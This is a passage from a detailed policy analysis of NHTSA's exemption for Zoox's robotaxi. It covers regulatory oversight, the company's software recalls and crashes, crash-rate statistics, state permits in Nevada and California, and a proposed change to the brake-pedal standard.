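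Adjustable terms also let NHTSA decide faster, since it can wait to assess later abilities until Zoox asks to use them. This is sensible, because a regulator can learn only a limited amount about driving in snow from a service in Las Vegas.

But the public has less say under this arrangement. In its March 2026 Federal Register notice inviting comments, NHTSA warned that it might later change operational terms by letter. People could comment on the idea of weather limits or reporting, but they had no draft of the authorization to review. Zoox could discuss the conditions with NHTSA before the agency issued them.

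Each new authorization widens the gap between the operations the public commented on and those NHTSA allows. NHTSA publishes its authorization letters, but residents of a new city may learn of a decision only after the agency has made it. The vehicles that people commented on in spring 2026 ran at limited speeds in a few places. By 2028, the same exemption could cover thousands of robotaxis in many cities, with different software and in worse weather, without NHTSA having to take further public comment.

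Conventional robotaxis can expand without NHTSA's permission, so from Zoox's perspective even an authorization without public comment is an extra hurdle. But the objection still holds. NHTSA found that the exemption served the public interest partly because the agency could supervise the vehicles, so how it makes those supervisory decisions matters.

NHTSA's discretion is a risk for Zoox too. The company must invest heavily in vehicles and depots, yet the agency can narrow or suspend its service without first terminating the exemption. A new administration might tighten the terms, or loosen them for political reasons, and either is easier when the agency can act by letter. NHTSA's guidance sets no criteria for expansion. Published criteria, such as a maximum rate of blocked lanes over a certain number of miles, would make the process more predictable for Zoox and easier for outsiders to check.

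The law probably allows the arrangement. Section 30113 lets NHTSA grant exemptions "on terms the Secretary considers appropriate", and nothing in that phrase requires the terms to stay fixed. This power would be harder to challenge than NHTSA's broad reading of "selling", because Congress plainly left the choice of terms to the agency. An opponent might do best to challenge an authorization so much wider than the first that it amounted to a new exemption, which would require public comment under the Act.

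The unions complained more broadly about what they called "governing by exemption". The Transportation Trades Department pointed to earlier guidance in which NHTSA warned companies not to seek an exemption merely because a standard interfered with their preferred design, and suggested that a vehicle very unlike anything on the road might need a rule change instead. The coalition feared that Zoox's terms would in practice become the industry standard without going through the procedure that a real standard requires.

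This complaint has some merit, but a small, temporary exemption can also help NHTSA write a better rule. The cap and the expiry date limit the harm if NHTSA has judged wrongly. The complaint would be much stronger if the agency kept renewing exemptions and widening authorizations without ever issuing the standard.

NHTSA could address much of the objection by taking public comments before it lets Zoox enter a new city or drive in heavy rain, and handling smaller changes by letter. The Safety Act does not prevent this. Taking comments would delay some expansions by about a month, but urgent restrictions could still take effect immediately.

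## Zoox's crashes and recalls, and what its safety record can show

How far NHTSA should let Zoox expand depends largely on how well its vehicles drive, and most of the public evidence comes from the agency's recall and investigation files. Zoox recalled its driving software five times between March 2025 and July 2026. Each recall meant a software update, and no customer had to bring in a vehicle for repair because Zoox owns them all. Zoox had installed four of the five updates before it filed the corresponding recalls.

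| Recall filed | What the software did | Injuries | Vehicles | Update complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 13, 2025 | Braked harder than necessary | Three, in four collisions | 258 | November 7, 2024 |
| May 1, 2025 | Wrongly predicted that a car edging out of a driveway would keep going | None | 270 | April 17, 2025 |
| May 22, 2025 | Could lose track of a person lying beside the vehicle and start moving | Minor, from the collision that came first | 270 | May 21, 2025 |
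| December 22, 2025 | Crossed lane lines needlessly near intersections | None | 332 | December 19, 2025 |
| July 8, 2026 | Failed to detect heavy smoke | None | 105 | July 15, 2026 |

The smoke recall covered only Zoox's robotaxis, while the first four recalls also covered ordinary cars that Zoox had fitted with its sensors and software and was testing with a person at the wheel. The drop from 332 vehicles to 105 therefore doesn't mean that the robotaxi fleet shrank.

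### Hard braking in 2024

In April 2024, two motorcyclists ran into the back of Zoox test cars, four days apart. According to Zoox, the first was accelerating in Las Vegas, apparently to overtake, when the software braked too hard in response to a bicyclist alongside the car. The second was riding between lanes in San Francisco and came up quickly from behind, and the software wrongly predicted a collision and braked. Both cars had a safety driver on board.

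NHTSA opened an investigation on May 10, 2024, and asked Zoox for data on every hard-braking event above certain thresholds. The agency concluded from these data that Zoox vehicles had contributed to four collisions (NHTSA, *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles*, 2025). All four involved a "vulnerable road user", a category that includes pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and three caused an injury. NHTSA's general crash-reporting order did not cover one of the four, so the agency might well have missed it if it had looked only at crash reports.

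Zoox updated its test cars in July 2024 and its robotaxis in November. It told NHTSA that neither braking fault had occurred on a robotaxi, and that neither was a defect because the situations were rare and the consequences mild. It filed the recall in March 2025 "in light of NHTSA's position".

Zoox's argument about rarity was reasonable, and a motorcyclist who follows too closely shares the blame for hitting a car that brakes. Its argument about severity is weaker, since a motorcyclist can easily be badly hurt in such a crash. NHTSA closed the investigation on March 31, 2025, after Zoox's data indicated that the update had resolved the problem.

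### Two robotaxi crashes in spring 2025

On April 8, 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi was travelling in Las Vegas when a passenger car crept towards its lane from the side. The robotaxi predicted that the car would pull out, so it slowed and steered to the right, but the car stopped to let it pass, Carrier Management reported. The two collided, but nobody was hurt.

Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) identifies an "inaccurately confident prediction" as the cause. Zoox's software relied on a single prediction of whether a car nosing out of a driveway would go or stop, while a cautious driver would allow for both. Above 40 miles per hour, the software could not recover in time when that prediction was wrong.

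Zoox stopped all its driverless vehicles. Two days later, after simulations showed that the fault occurred only above 40 miles per hour, Zoox resumed service in lower-speed areas. By April 17, every vehicle on public roads had new software. The repair mattered for the later demonstration service, which could use roads around Las Vegas with speed limits above 40 miles per hour.

Three weeks after the update, on May 8, an e-scooter rider in San Francisco hit an empty robotaxi that had stopped, and fell right beside it. The robotaxi then started to move but did not touch the rider, who had minor injuries from the collision. According to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), the software could stop detecting a person lying next to the vehicle when the vehicle was stationary or moving at less than half a metre per second.

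This fault did no harm, but it was potentially the most dangerous of the five. Cruise's driverless programme collapsed after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Zoox said that a separate system detects impacts and alerts its remote staff, but in San Francisco the robotaxi still moved. Zoox again stopped all driverless operations, this time until it installed new software on May 21.

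### Sixty-two lane crossings

On August 26, 2025, three weeks after Zoox received its demonstration exemption, one of its robotaxis made a wide right turn, crossed partly into the opposing lane and stopped in front of oncoming traffic. Zoox began searching its driving data for similar events, and by December 5 it had found 62 cases in which a vehicle had needlessly crossed a lane line at or near an intersection, about four a week.

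Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) gives several causes for the crossings. The software sometimes misidentified double-parked vehicles, reacted badly to a sudden change of route, or maneuvered clumsily to avoid blocking cross traffic. An update on November 7 fixed some of these problems, and another on December 19 addressed more. None of the crossings led to a collision.

In one respect this is the most reassuring of the recalls, because Zoox found a pattern and dealt with it before anyone was hurt. But a vehicle that stops in front of oncoming traffic relies on other drivers to notice it, and the first repair took more than ten weeks and the second nearly four months. Zoox did not report pausing its service in the meantime, although it had done so after the two spring crashes.

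The report also doesn't show whether 62 needless line crossings is a large number, which depends on how far the fleet drove. The rate would be about one every 1,600 miles if the fleet drove 100,000 miles in that period, or about one every 32,000 miles if it drove two million.

### The smoke recall

On June 20, 2026, an empty robotaxi came upon a fire that emergency crews were fighting. Moriarty (2026) reports in *Zoox CEO says autonomous vehicles need regulation* that this happened in Las Vegas. Heavy smoke hid the scene, and the crews had not yet closed the road with cones.

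The robotaxi drove in, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote assistant then guided it as it reversed out, according to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026). Afterwards the crews put out cones that blocked two of the three through lanes. Zoox identified no injuries.

Zoox notified NHTSA on June 25, the fourth business day after the event. The demonstration exemption allowed five business days for reporting incidents without a crash or an injury. The company spent the next two weeks investigating the cause and looking for similar events, and said it found none. Its safety committee decided on July 7 to recall the software, which had been on the road since April 23.

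Zoox filed the recall on July 8, before the new software was ready, and meanwhile strengthened its existing measures for keeping vehicles away from active fires. It released the update to all 105 recalled robotaxis on July 15 and filed an amended report on July 16. NHTSA acknowledged the recall the same day in *ADS Software May Fail to Detect and Respond to Heavy Smoke* (2026) and warned that the fault could increase the risk of a crash or impede emergency crews.

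The terms of the demonstration exemption already prohibited driving in heavy smoke, but they allowed temporary departures when a vehicle needed to react safely to a sudden emergency or unexpected conditions. That exception might excuse a robotaxi that smoke suddenly surrounds, or one that breaks a rule while getting out of danger. It is harder to apply to a robotaxi that drives into smoke because its software hasn't detected it. NHTSA did not say in its acknowledgement whether Zoox broke the terms.

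As the event shows, a ban on driving in smoke, fog or heavy rain works only if the vehicle or its supervisors can recognise those conditions. Zoox's staff can check a weather forecast before sending out the fleet, but a forecast would not have warned them about smoke from a burning building.

NHTSA announced the commercial exemption 15 days after the software update. The recall was not much of a legal obstacle, because the finding of equal safety mainly concerned the vehicle's equipment and Zoox had already replaced the software. But by Zoox's account the problem had occurred only once, so 15 days of driving couldn't show that the repair worked, and NHTSA had to rely on Zoox's simulations and tests.

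In August Zoox's chief executive, Aicha Evans, answered questions about the fire on television and said that autonomous vehicles need regulation, according to Moriarty.

### Injured test drivers

Injuries to test drivers also came to public attention a month after the grant. The news site TechCrunch examined workplace-injury records for 2024 and 2025 and found that test drivers at Waymo and Zoox had suffered sprains and whiplash when their cars braked or swerved suddenly, according to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*. Some needed months off work, according to Richman (2026), in *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*.

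Up to eight of the injuries occurred at Zoox and 16 among Waymo's contract drivers, according to 凤凰网's *谷歌亚马逊自动驾驶翻车！安全员变身试验品* (2026), a Chinese account of the findings. The cars were converted models such as the Toyota Highlander, not Zoox's robotaxi, and they had not hit anything.

Some of the Zoox injuries may date from before the July 2024 braking update. They still matter for the robotaxi because its passengers also can't see a sudden stop coming, and half of them ride facing backwards. The injuries also show that a crash count can miss people who were hurt, because a sudden stop can injure someone inside the car without a collision.

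### The missing mileage

Evans welcomed the exemption, saying that Zoox was "maintaining the highest standards of safety", and the company said that more than half a million people had ridden in its vehicles. *A robotaxi with no steering wheel just got the green light*, an Associated Press report (Funk and O'Neil, 2026), includes both statements and two sets of criticism.

Peter Kurdock, general counsel of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, complained that Zoox had not given detailed evidence that its vehicles could operate safely. "There really was no data behind the promises," he said. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by car insurers, objected that most companies don't report how many miles their automated vehicles drive, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

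Jonathan Morrison, NHTSA's administrator, replied that when the agency sees unsafe behaviour, "we jump on that really quickly". The recalls partly support this, although the braking investigation took ten months to produce one. But responding quickly to incidents doesn't show how often they happen. The count of half a million riders doesn't help much either, because a ride may be one mile or ten, and the vehicles also drive empty. The robotaxis in the two spring crashes and in the smoke had no passengers.

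A week before the grant, IIHS showed how much difference mileage makes. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) examined the crash reports that companies with automated vehicles filed with NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024. Many described trivial contact that no ordinary driver would report, so the researchers read each account and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. Their answer was yes for five of Zoox's 53 crashes and "maybe" for another five.

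Whether ten crashes is a good or a bad record depends on how many miles Zoox has driven, which the company does not publish. Human drivers in the study's comparison cities had about 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, excluding freeways. Zoox would match that rate if it had driven about 2.5 million miles. Its rate would be half the human rate if it had driven five million miles, and about two and a half times the human rate if it had driven one million.

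Even with the mileage, these crashes would not show much about the robotaxi. In the study's data, all the crashes with nobody in the driver's seat and no remote operator involved Waymo vehicles, and all those with only a remote operator involved Cruise vehicles. Nearly all of Zoox's crashes must therefore have happened with a driver in the vehicle, and a test driver can prevent a crash that the software would have caused.

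Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, so Teoh and colleagues could calculate its crash rate. They found 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles, 68% below the human rate. This is good evidence that a driverless taxi can crash less than people do, but the result can't be applied to Zoox because its software and vehicle are different.

Zoox had to send NHTSA each robotaxi's monthly mileage along with the crash reports, so the agency could have calculated a crash rate before it granted the commercial exemption, and perhaps it did. Kurdock's complaint is fair about what outsiders can check, but NHTSA had more data than the public does. Publishing one mileage total a month would answer much of the criticism and probably wouldn't reveal any secrets to competitors.

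### How many miles would prove the point?

Suppose a fleet drives N miles and nobody dies. A clean record is encouraging, but a fairly dangerous fleet could also have one by luck if N is small. If the true death rate is r per mile, and deaths occur independently of one another, the chance of seeing none is

P(no deaths) = e^(−rN)

To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the clean record, set this chance at 5%. Then rN is the natural logarithm of 20, which is almost exactly 3, and so

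r = 3/N

This is the 95% upper bound on the death rate. If the true rate were higher, the chance of recording no deaths would have been less than 5%.

Waymo's record shows that an absence of fatal crashes can be weak evidence of safety. Its cars had none in the roughly 50 million driverless miles of the IIHS study, which puts the upper bound on their fatal crash rate at 6 per 100 million miles. Human drivers in the same places were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million. Waymo may well have been much safer than the human drivers, but 50 million miles were too few to prove it.

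About 1.1 people die in traffic for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. Zoox would need to drive about 273 million miles without a death to bring the upper bound on its death rate down to that figure. The times in the table are based on each robotaxi driving an assumed 50,000 miles a year, or about 137 miles a day, and would double if each drove half that. The rates for the other three events come from Teoh and colleagues and exclude freeways.

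| Event | Human rate | Miles needed with no such event | 105 robotaxis | 5,000 robotaxis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic death, national | 1.1 per 100 million miles | 273 million | 52 years | 13 months |
| Involvement in a fatal crash | 2.2 per 100 million miles | 136 million | 26 years | 6.5 months |
| Involvement in an injury crash | 1.49 per million miles | 2 million | 4.6 months | 3 days |
| Involvement in a police-reported crash | 4.06 per million miles | 740,000 | 7 weeks | 1 day |

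Zoox's fleet of July 2026 would take half a century to match the national death rate in this sense. A fleet of 5,000 vehicles would take about a year, but Zoox can't put that many on the road at once. If it built as many as the exemption allows, at a steady pace, it would have about 2,500 on average over the two years. Those would drive about 250 million miles, so even then the exemption would expire before Zoox had driven the necessary distance.

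Zoox would also be unlikely to drive that far without a death unless its fleet were much safer than the average American driver. A fleet with the average death rate would have a 5% chance of doing so, compared with 22% at half that rate and 74% at a tenth of it. A single death would raise the distance needed to about 430 million miles, even if the software had nothing to do with it, for instance if a drunk driver hit a robotaxi waiting at a red light.

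A regulator that required statistical proof about deaths before allowing a commercial service would never allow one. Zoox can't drive enough miles to provide that proof without thousands of vehicles, and it has little reason to build them if it can't charge for rides.

### What more frequent events can show

A comparison based on injury crashes would take much less time. At the assumed 50,000 miles a year each, 105 robotaxis would drive 5.25 million miles in a year. Average human drivers would be involved in about eight injury crashes over that distance. If Zoox's vehicles had two, the 95% upper bound on their rate would be 1.2 per million miles, still below the human rate of 1.49. NHTSA may already have had data from nearly enough miles for such a comparison when it granted the exemption, since Zoox had been running dozens of robotaxis for a year under the demonstration terms.

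Police records miss about a third of human drivers' injury crashes, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which makes people look safer than they are. But an empty robotaxi has no occupants to injure, which makes robotaxis look safer too, and about half of the Waymo vehicles in the study's police-reportable driverless crashes were empty. Zoox also avoids bad weather and, in San Francisco, kept to slow streets under the demonstration terms, so a fair benchmark would be human driving on the same streets in the same conditions.

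A low rate of injury crashes doesn't guarantee a low death rate either. Most injury crashes are minor collisions between cars, and software can be very good at avoiding those while still having a rare fault that kills. For example, Zoox's failure to keep track of a person lying beside the vehicle might have caused no injuries for millions of miles and then a severe one.

Rare faults of that kind are easier to find by looking at events that occur every week, such as hard braking, needless lane crossings and calls for remote help. NHTSA receives reports of all three under the exemption. Nobody can calculate a death rate from these events, because the number of needless lane crossings per fatal crash is unknown. But they can reveal a fault before it hurts anyone, as they did in autumn 2025, and the agency can see within weeks whether an update has made the events less common.

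Frequent events are also more useful because Zoox keeps changing the software, which limits the time to collect data on each version. The version that failed to detect smoke had been in use for 58 days when the robotaxi reached the fire. On the same assumption about mileage, the whole fleet would have driven about 830,000 miles in that time, too few to establish even an injury rate for that software. A fleet of 5,000 would cover nearly 40 million miles in 58 days. NHTSA would then learn much faster whether a new version was worse than the last, but by then thousands of robotaxis would have been driving with the fault.

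## Paid rides in Las Vegas and the permits still needed in California

Zoox charged its first fares in Las Vegas on August 10, 2026, eleven days after NHTSA announced the exemption. In late November, it was still offering only an early rider programme in San Francisco, where it runs the same model of robotaxi. State law explains most of the difference. Nevada was ready to allow fares from the summer of 2025, but federal law still prevented them. California requires two permits that Zoox did not have when NHTSA made its decision.

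### What Nevada requires

Two Nevada agencies had to act before Zoox could run a taxi service. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) controls testing on public roads and authorized Zoox's robotaxi in 2023. At first, the vehicles carried only employees near the company's buildings, at about 35 miles per hour, according to Vegas Inc's *Robotaxis green-lighted to hit Las Vegas roads*. Electronics360 reports that their route later grew from a loop of about a mile to one of five miles. DMV clearance alone does not allow a company to charge passengers, as Hoodline's *Tesla aims to flood Las Vegas streets with 5,000 robotaxis* (2026) notes.

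To charge for rides in Las Vegas, a company needs a permit from the Nevada Transportation Authority, the state's regulator of passenger transport. Zoox asked to run up to 100 vehicles in a specified part of Clark County during its first 12 months, according to the Authority's *Notice of Application* (2025). Anyone with a direct and substantial interest had a month to ask to take part in the case, and others could file protests or comments. State rules published by Justia set a fee of $6,000 for a fleet of that size and let the Authority hold a hearing.

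On June 18, 2025, the Nevada Transportation Authority gave Zoox interim permission to carry passengers in up to 65 vehicles, "as free rides only" (*Order and Permit*, 2025). Zoox was still relying on its own certification of the robotaxi then, because NHTSA did not grant the demonstration exemption until August.

That August, a spokeswoman for the Authority said Zoox would get its permit for paid rides once it submitted several items commissioners had required at its hearing. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Zoox's Las Vegas robotaxi service moved closer to reality with federal exemption* quotes her and a Zoox spokeswoman, who said the federal exemption would not affect the company's plans for a paid launch. But the exemption barred fares, so Zoox could not have charged riders even if it had submitted those items immediately.

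The Nevada Transportation Authority (2026) has described what it requires of three other companies, Tesla, Waymo and Uber's subsidiary Aviari, whose applications it approved on August 20, 2026. Zoox's permit comes under the same chapter of state law, so its terms are probably similar. The companies must:

- document vehicle inspections, carry the required insurance and keep maintenance records;
- submit their rates before they carry the public, and give the Authority information about their apps;
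- follow rules on accessibility, discrimination and receipts;
- report crashes, and give local emergency services a contact who is available 24 hours a day;
- get approval before they change the service area or the conditions in which the vehicles drive.

Most of these requirements would make sense for any taxi company, and none sets a minimum number of test miles or a maximum crash rate. The Authority can examine the driving when it approves the service area and operating conditions, but its published summary doesn't describe how closely it looks.

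It also limits the size of each fleet, which restricts Zoox in Las Vegas much more than the federal cap of 2,500 vehicles a year does. An amendment of July 16, 2026 allows it 100 vehicles, according to Electrek's *Nevada caps Tesla’s Vegas ‘Robotaxi’ fleet at 10*, and about 50 were running on the Strip in August.

The Authority can change its limits quickly. Tesla asked for 5,000 vehicles and on July 27 received permission for ten, with a top speed of 45 miles per hour and no airport service. TNW's *Tesla asked Las Vegas for 5,000 robotaxis and Nevada granted 10* notes that this was an interim order, though Electrek read it as a severe verdict on Tesla's request. Less than four weeks later, commissioners approved the full 5,000. They allowed Waymo and Aviari 1,000 each. Zoox was the first of the four to get a Nevada permit, but in August it had the smallest approved fleet. It had only 105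 robotaxis in the country in July, so it had little immediate use for a higher limit.

### Fares and riders in Las Vegas

Most reports that Zoox would start charging fares on August 10 appeared before that date. AviationPros' *Zoox Launches First Fully Driverless Robotaxi Service at Las Vegas Airport*, published after Zoox extended the service to the airport in September, confirms that the company began charging on August 10.

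A fare consists of a base charge plus charges for distance and time. Passengers may also pay taxes and a fee for certain places, such as the airport, the Sphere and T-Mobile Arena, according to KTNV's *Zoox to begin charging for robotaxi rides in Las Vegas*. Zoox declined to give further details of its rates, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon's Zoox to Levy Fares, in US First for Controls-Free Taxis* (2026), and said only that prices would be similar to the "comfort" tier of other ride-hailing services. Reuters' *Amazon’s Zoox to start paid robotaxi rides in Vegas next week* (2026) puts that tier at about 20% to 40% above a standard fare. In Las Vegas Then and Now's *Zoox Robotaxis in Las Vegas*, a local blogger who had taken several rides found the price "a hair higher than Uber".

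Zoox calculates the fare from the best available route and shows it to passengers before they book. If the robotaxi takes a longer route, the passenger pays nothing extra. This is sensible for a driverless taxi, because its software may avoid a junction for reasons the passenger can't question.

By early August, Zoox's robotaxis had driven more than 3 million miles on public roads and carried nearly a million riders across Las Vegas, San Francisco, Austin and Miami, according to Axios' *Zoox's big bet on robotaxis starts in Las Vegas* (2026). A week earlier, the Associated Press had put the number of riders at more than half a million, presumably using an older company figure. Waymo had driven more than 220 million miles by early August and was completing about 500,000 trips a week.

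With the mileage figure, Zoox's critics have a little of what they had asked for. At the rate that Teoh and colleagues used, human drivers would have about 12 police-reported crashes over 3 million miles. But Zoox's total isn't broken down by city or year, so outsiders still can't match crashes to the miles driven in the same place and period.

When Zoox opened its free service to the public in September 2025, passengers could travel only between five places, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal. Two of them, Resorts World and the entertainment complex AREA15, had zones reserved for Zoox and staff to answer questions, as TechYes' *Zoox amazon robotaxi las vegas public* describes. Fixed stops let a robotaxi company choose safe places to pull over and study them in advance. But they make the service less useful, and Zoox planned to add destinations until the service worked more like Uber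 or Lyft.

The company still uses designated areas at busy venues. Its app lets passengers choose lights and sounds to help them recognise their vehicle in a crowd, Axios reports, and the doors open only on the safest side of the street. Interior cameras check that the cabin is clean before the next passenger. A taxi driver would otherwise do some of this work. Passengers are likely to be less forgiving now that they pay, and Zoox's chief executive, Aicha Evans, called paid operations "a new hard", according to TNW's *Zoox will start charging for robotaxi rides in Las Vegas*.

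On September 3, Zoox started serving its first airport, Harry Reid International. Its robotaxis can take travellers from there to several resorts on the Strip, the convention center and the Sphere, according to KTNV's *Zoox robotaxis now picking up and dropping off travelers*. They stop at both terminals. Most stops are on Level 0, but passengers flying from Terminal 1 get out near check-in.

Zoox needed several months of testing and mapping to meet the Clark County Department of Aviation's requirements for access to the airport terminals. Neither NHTSA nor the state could grant that access. Waymo, Tesla and Aviari also need the county's consent, although the airport lies inside the service area that the state approved for them.

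### California's two permits

California also divides the decision between two agencies, but it requires more evidence about how the vehicles drive. Its DMV decides whether a company may test or deploy automated vehicles on public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission regulates companies that carry passengers for money. When NHTSA granted the exemption, EVwire reported that Zoox needs a driverless deployment permit from each agency before it can charge fares.

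The DMV requires a company to test with a safety driver, then without one, before it applies to deploy. In 2020, Zoox received permission for driverless tests near its Foster City headquarters. According to ITS International, applicants at the time needed $5 million in insurance or a bond and had to confirm that they had tested the vehicles under controlled conditions similar to those in the planned test area. They also had to report any collision within ten days.

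In early 2023, the DMV let Zoox use the purpose-built robotaxi on about a mile of public road between two of its offices. According to Freethink's *Zoox deploys first-of-their-kind robotaxis in California*, the vehicle was limited to 35 miles per hour and four passengers, all employees. By September 2025, Zoox's driverless testing permit covered San Francisco as well as Foster City.

The California DMV approved new rules on April 28, 2026. Companies must now drive 50,000 test miles in each phase for light vehicles, according to Fredly's *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). They must also submit "a structured safety case" covering the vehicle's hardware and software and the company's operations. The state is introducing parts of the rules over several months (TTNews, *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*),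 so what Zoox must provide may depend on when it applies.

The mileage requirement is modest for a company like Zoox. Twenty robotaxis that each drove 100 miles a day would cover 50,000 miles in 25 days. That distance is far too short to establish an injury rate.

The safety case requires much more. It is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Zoox would have to explain what could go wrong when its robotaxi drives in San Francisco, what it has done about each danger, and why the remaining risk is acceptable. NHTSA's finding about the vehicle's equipment can't replace this explanation. Because Zoox writes the safety case itself, the document's value depends on how thoroughly the DMV examines it.

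The federal exemption removed the obstacle that NHTSA's 2024 inspection had created in California, because Zoox now has permission for the parts that don't meet federal safety standards.

The Commission's permit covers the passenger service. Under the system the Commission adopted in 2020, a company must have the DMV's deployment permit before it can get permission to charge for driverless rides. It must also submit a plan for protecting passengers on those rides and report regularly on its trips.

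Nuro needs the same two California permits for a robotaxi service that uses the Lucid Gravity, an ordinary SUV, according to Business2Community. So Zoox would have had to apply for both permits even if its vehicle had a steering wheel.

Zoox has been able to offer free rides in San Francisco because they count as testing. California lets companies carry members of the public during tests as long as they don't charge, and the Commission likewise separates unpaid pilot services from paid deployment. The ban on fares helps keep a service small while regulators learn about it, since a company that loses money on every ride has less reason to expand. It has little to do with the danger of any one trip, because a cyclist faces the same risk from a robotaxi whether or not its passenger has paid.

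Zoox had neither deployment permit on July 30, 2026, and in August it did not disclose when it would charge fares outside Las Vegas. *Zoox Robotaxi Launches in Santa Monica* (Hall, 2026) described its San Francisco service on November 25 as an early rider programme and only its Las Vegas service as paid, so Zoox probably still lacked at least one of the permits then.

Robotaxi companies can face further approvals and restrictions after California grants them a permit. In August 2026, Waymo needed the Commission's approval to expand in the Bay Area and Los Angeles and to enter Sacramento and San Diego (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*). In November, the DMV ordered the company to stop driving on the state's freeways. *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways* (FOX 11 Los Angeles, 2026) reported that Waymo linked the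 order to encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. NHTSA has no operational authorization for Waymo that it could have restricted this way.

### Other cities

Zoox's newest location is Los Angeles, where it began driving its robotaxi in Santa Monica in November 2026, with rides only for employees and their families and friends. It plans to open a waiting list in 2027, as it did for San Francisco. It needs the same two state permits before it can charge fares in either city.

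Zoox has carried passengers for free in Austin and Miami. A 2025 Texas law requires companies to get authorization from the state's motor vehicle department before they run driverless vehicles commercially, so Electrek's description of Texas and Florida as having "little to no regulations" is too sweeping for Texas. Florida has no comparable permit. It requires insurance and, since 2019, has barred local governments from imposing their own requirements on automated vehicles.

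| Place | Zoox's service in late 2026 | What paid rides still require |
|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas | Paid, open to the public | State approval to exceed 100 vehicles or change the service area |
| San Francisco | Early rider programme | Deployment permits from the DMV and the Public Utilities Commission |
| Los Angeles | Employees, families and friends | The same two permits |
| Austin | Free rides | State authorization for commercial driverless vehicles, if Zoox does not already have it |
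| Miami | Free rides | Compliance with Florida's insurance rules; no state taxi permit for driverless cars |

In every city, Zoox's federal operational authorization must also cover the service.

In September 2026, Zoox added Houston and San Diego to the ten metropolitan areas where it was already testing (Herger, 2026, *Zoox Starts Tests in Houston and San Diego*). It has no robotaxi service in those two cities or in five of its other test areas: Seattle, Atlanta, Dallas, Phoenix and Washington, D.C. In Houston and San Diego, the company is starting with sensor-equipped Toyota Highlanders, which need no federal exemption. A paid service in San Diego would need California's two permits, while one in Houston or Dallas would come under the Texas law.

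Some places may not allow robotaxi services for years, and Zoox's exemption would not help the company there. New York State abandoned a robotaxi proposal in February 2026, and New York City let Waymo's permit expire in March, TNW reports.

### How much say should cities have?

A city can still challenge a robotaxi service that the state has approved, as Santa Monica did with Waymo. Neighbours of two Waymo charging lots complained about beeping, glare and cars queuing in alleys, and some blocked the vehicles with their bodies. In November 2025 the city council voted 6–0 to declare the lots' overnight operations a public nuisance. Waymo sued, and the city countersued a week later. A judge barred overnight operations at the lots in July 2026, but an appeals court put that order on hold in September, according to Hall.

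Santa Monica was using its ordinary power over noise and land, which it could also use against a bus depot, and was not judging whether Waymo's software could drive safely. But a robotaxi company needs somewhere nearby to charge and clean its cars, so a city with no say over the driving can still make a service hard to run. Zoox may have had this in mind when it arrived a year later. The city manager praised it for "actively listening to residents".

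Supporters of local control can argue that the people who live with the problems should be able to address them. State and federal officials are unlikely to know which alley a charging lot will block or how much space is available outside an airport terminal. Local police and firefighters also have to deal with robotaxis that get in their way. In July 2026, NHTSA's administrator wrote that the agency had found "a clear pattern" of such interference, according to Inland News Today's *Amazon’s Zoox to begin charging for rides in Las Vegas* (2026). Nevada's requirement that companies give emergency services a 24-hour contact is a cheap and sensible response.

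Residents may also be able to object to a particular expansion only in a state or local proceeding, because NHTSA can approve an expansion by letter. Nevada invited protests before it considered Zoox's original application.

The case against local control is that it can duplicate work without making anyone safer. Zoox's twelve test areas lie in seven states and the District of Columbia. If each jurisdiction demanded its own evidence about the same software, the company would spend a great deal on paperwork, and small competitors might not be able to afford it. Separate city rules would be worse, because an ordinary taxi ride in Los Angeles County can cross several of its 88 cities. Few city governments employ engineers who can judge driving software. Local officials may also listen too readily to taxi drivers and others who would lose business.

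These objections are strong against letting each city set its own driving test, but much weaker against local decisions about airports, depots and emergency contacts, where conditions differ from place to place. Clark County's airport review delayed one part of Zoox's service by some months but did not stop the company from charging fares elsewhere in Las Vegas.

State permits are harder to replace than either side tends to admit, even though it would be wasteful in principle for fifty states to examine the same software. Until a federal driving standard exists, California's safety case is one of the few reviews that a company like Waymo must pass before it carries paying passengers in an ordinary car with nobody at the wheel. If Congress removed the state's power before setting that standard, Zoox would still have to answer to NHTSA under its exemption, while competitors whose cars have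 steering wheels could launch without a regulator first examining their driving.

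## The June 2026 brake-pedal proposal and other changes to the safety standards

While NHTSA considered Zoox's application, it was rewriting some of the standards that made the application necessary. On June 26, 2026, it proposed to drop the brake pedal requirement for vehicles that only a computer can drive. NHTSA published this proposal nearly five weeks before some July coverage of the Zoox exemption gave the impression that it was new. The White House office that reviews regulations had received the draft on May 6, according to *The On-Ramp* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Venable.

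Comments were due on July 27, but NHTSA moved the deadline to August 26 after the law firm Varnum asked for more time. The pedal requirement stays in force until NHTSA issues a final rule.

### What the brake standard requires now

*Standard No. 135; Light vehicle brake systems*, in the government's online eCFR, requires a foot control for the service brakes and a separate hand or foot control for the parking brake. The brake warning light must sit "in front of and in clear view of the driver". It comes on if the brakes lose fluid, the antilock system fails or the parking brake is on, among other conditions.

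The standard dates from 1995, but it includes tests for cars that send the signal from the pedal to the brakes electrically, and for brakes that run on electric power. A car can therefore comply without any mechanical link between the pedal and the wheels, though it must still have a pedal.

### What NHTSA proposed

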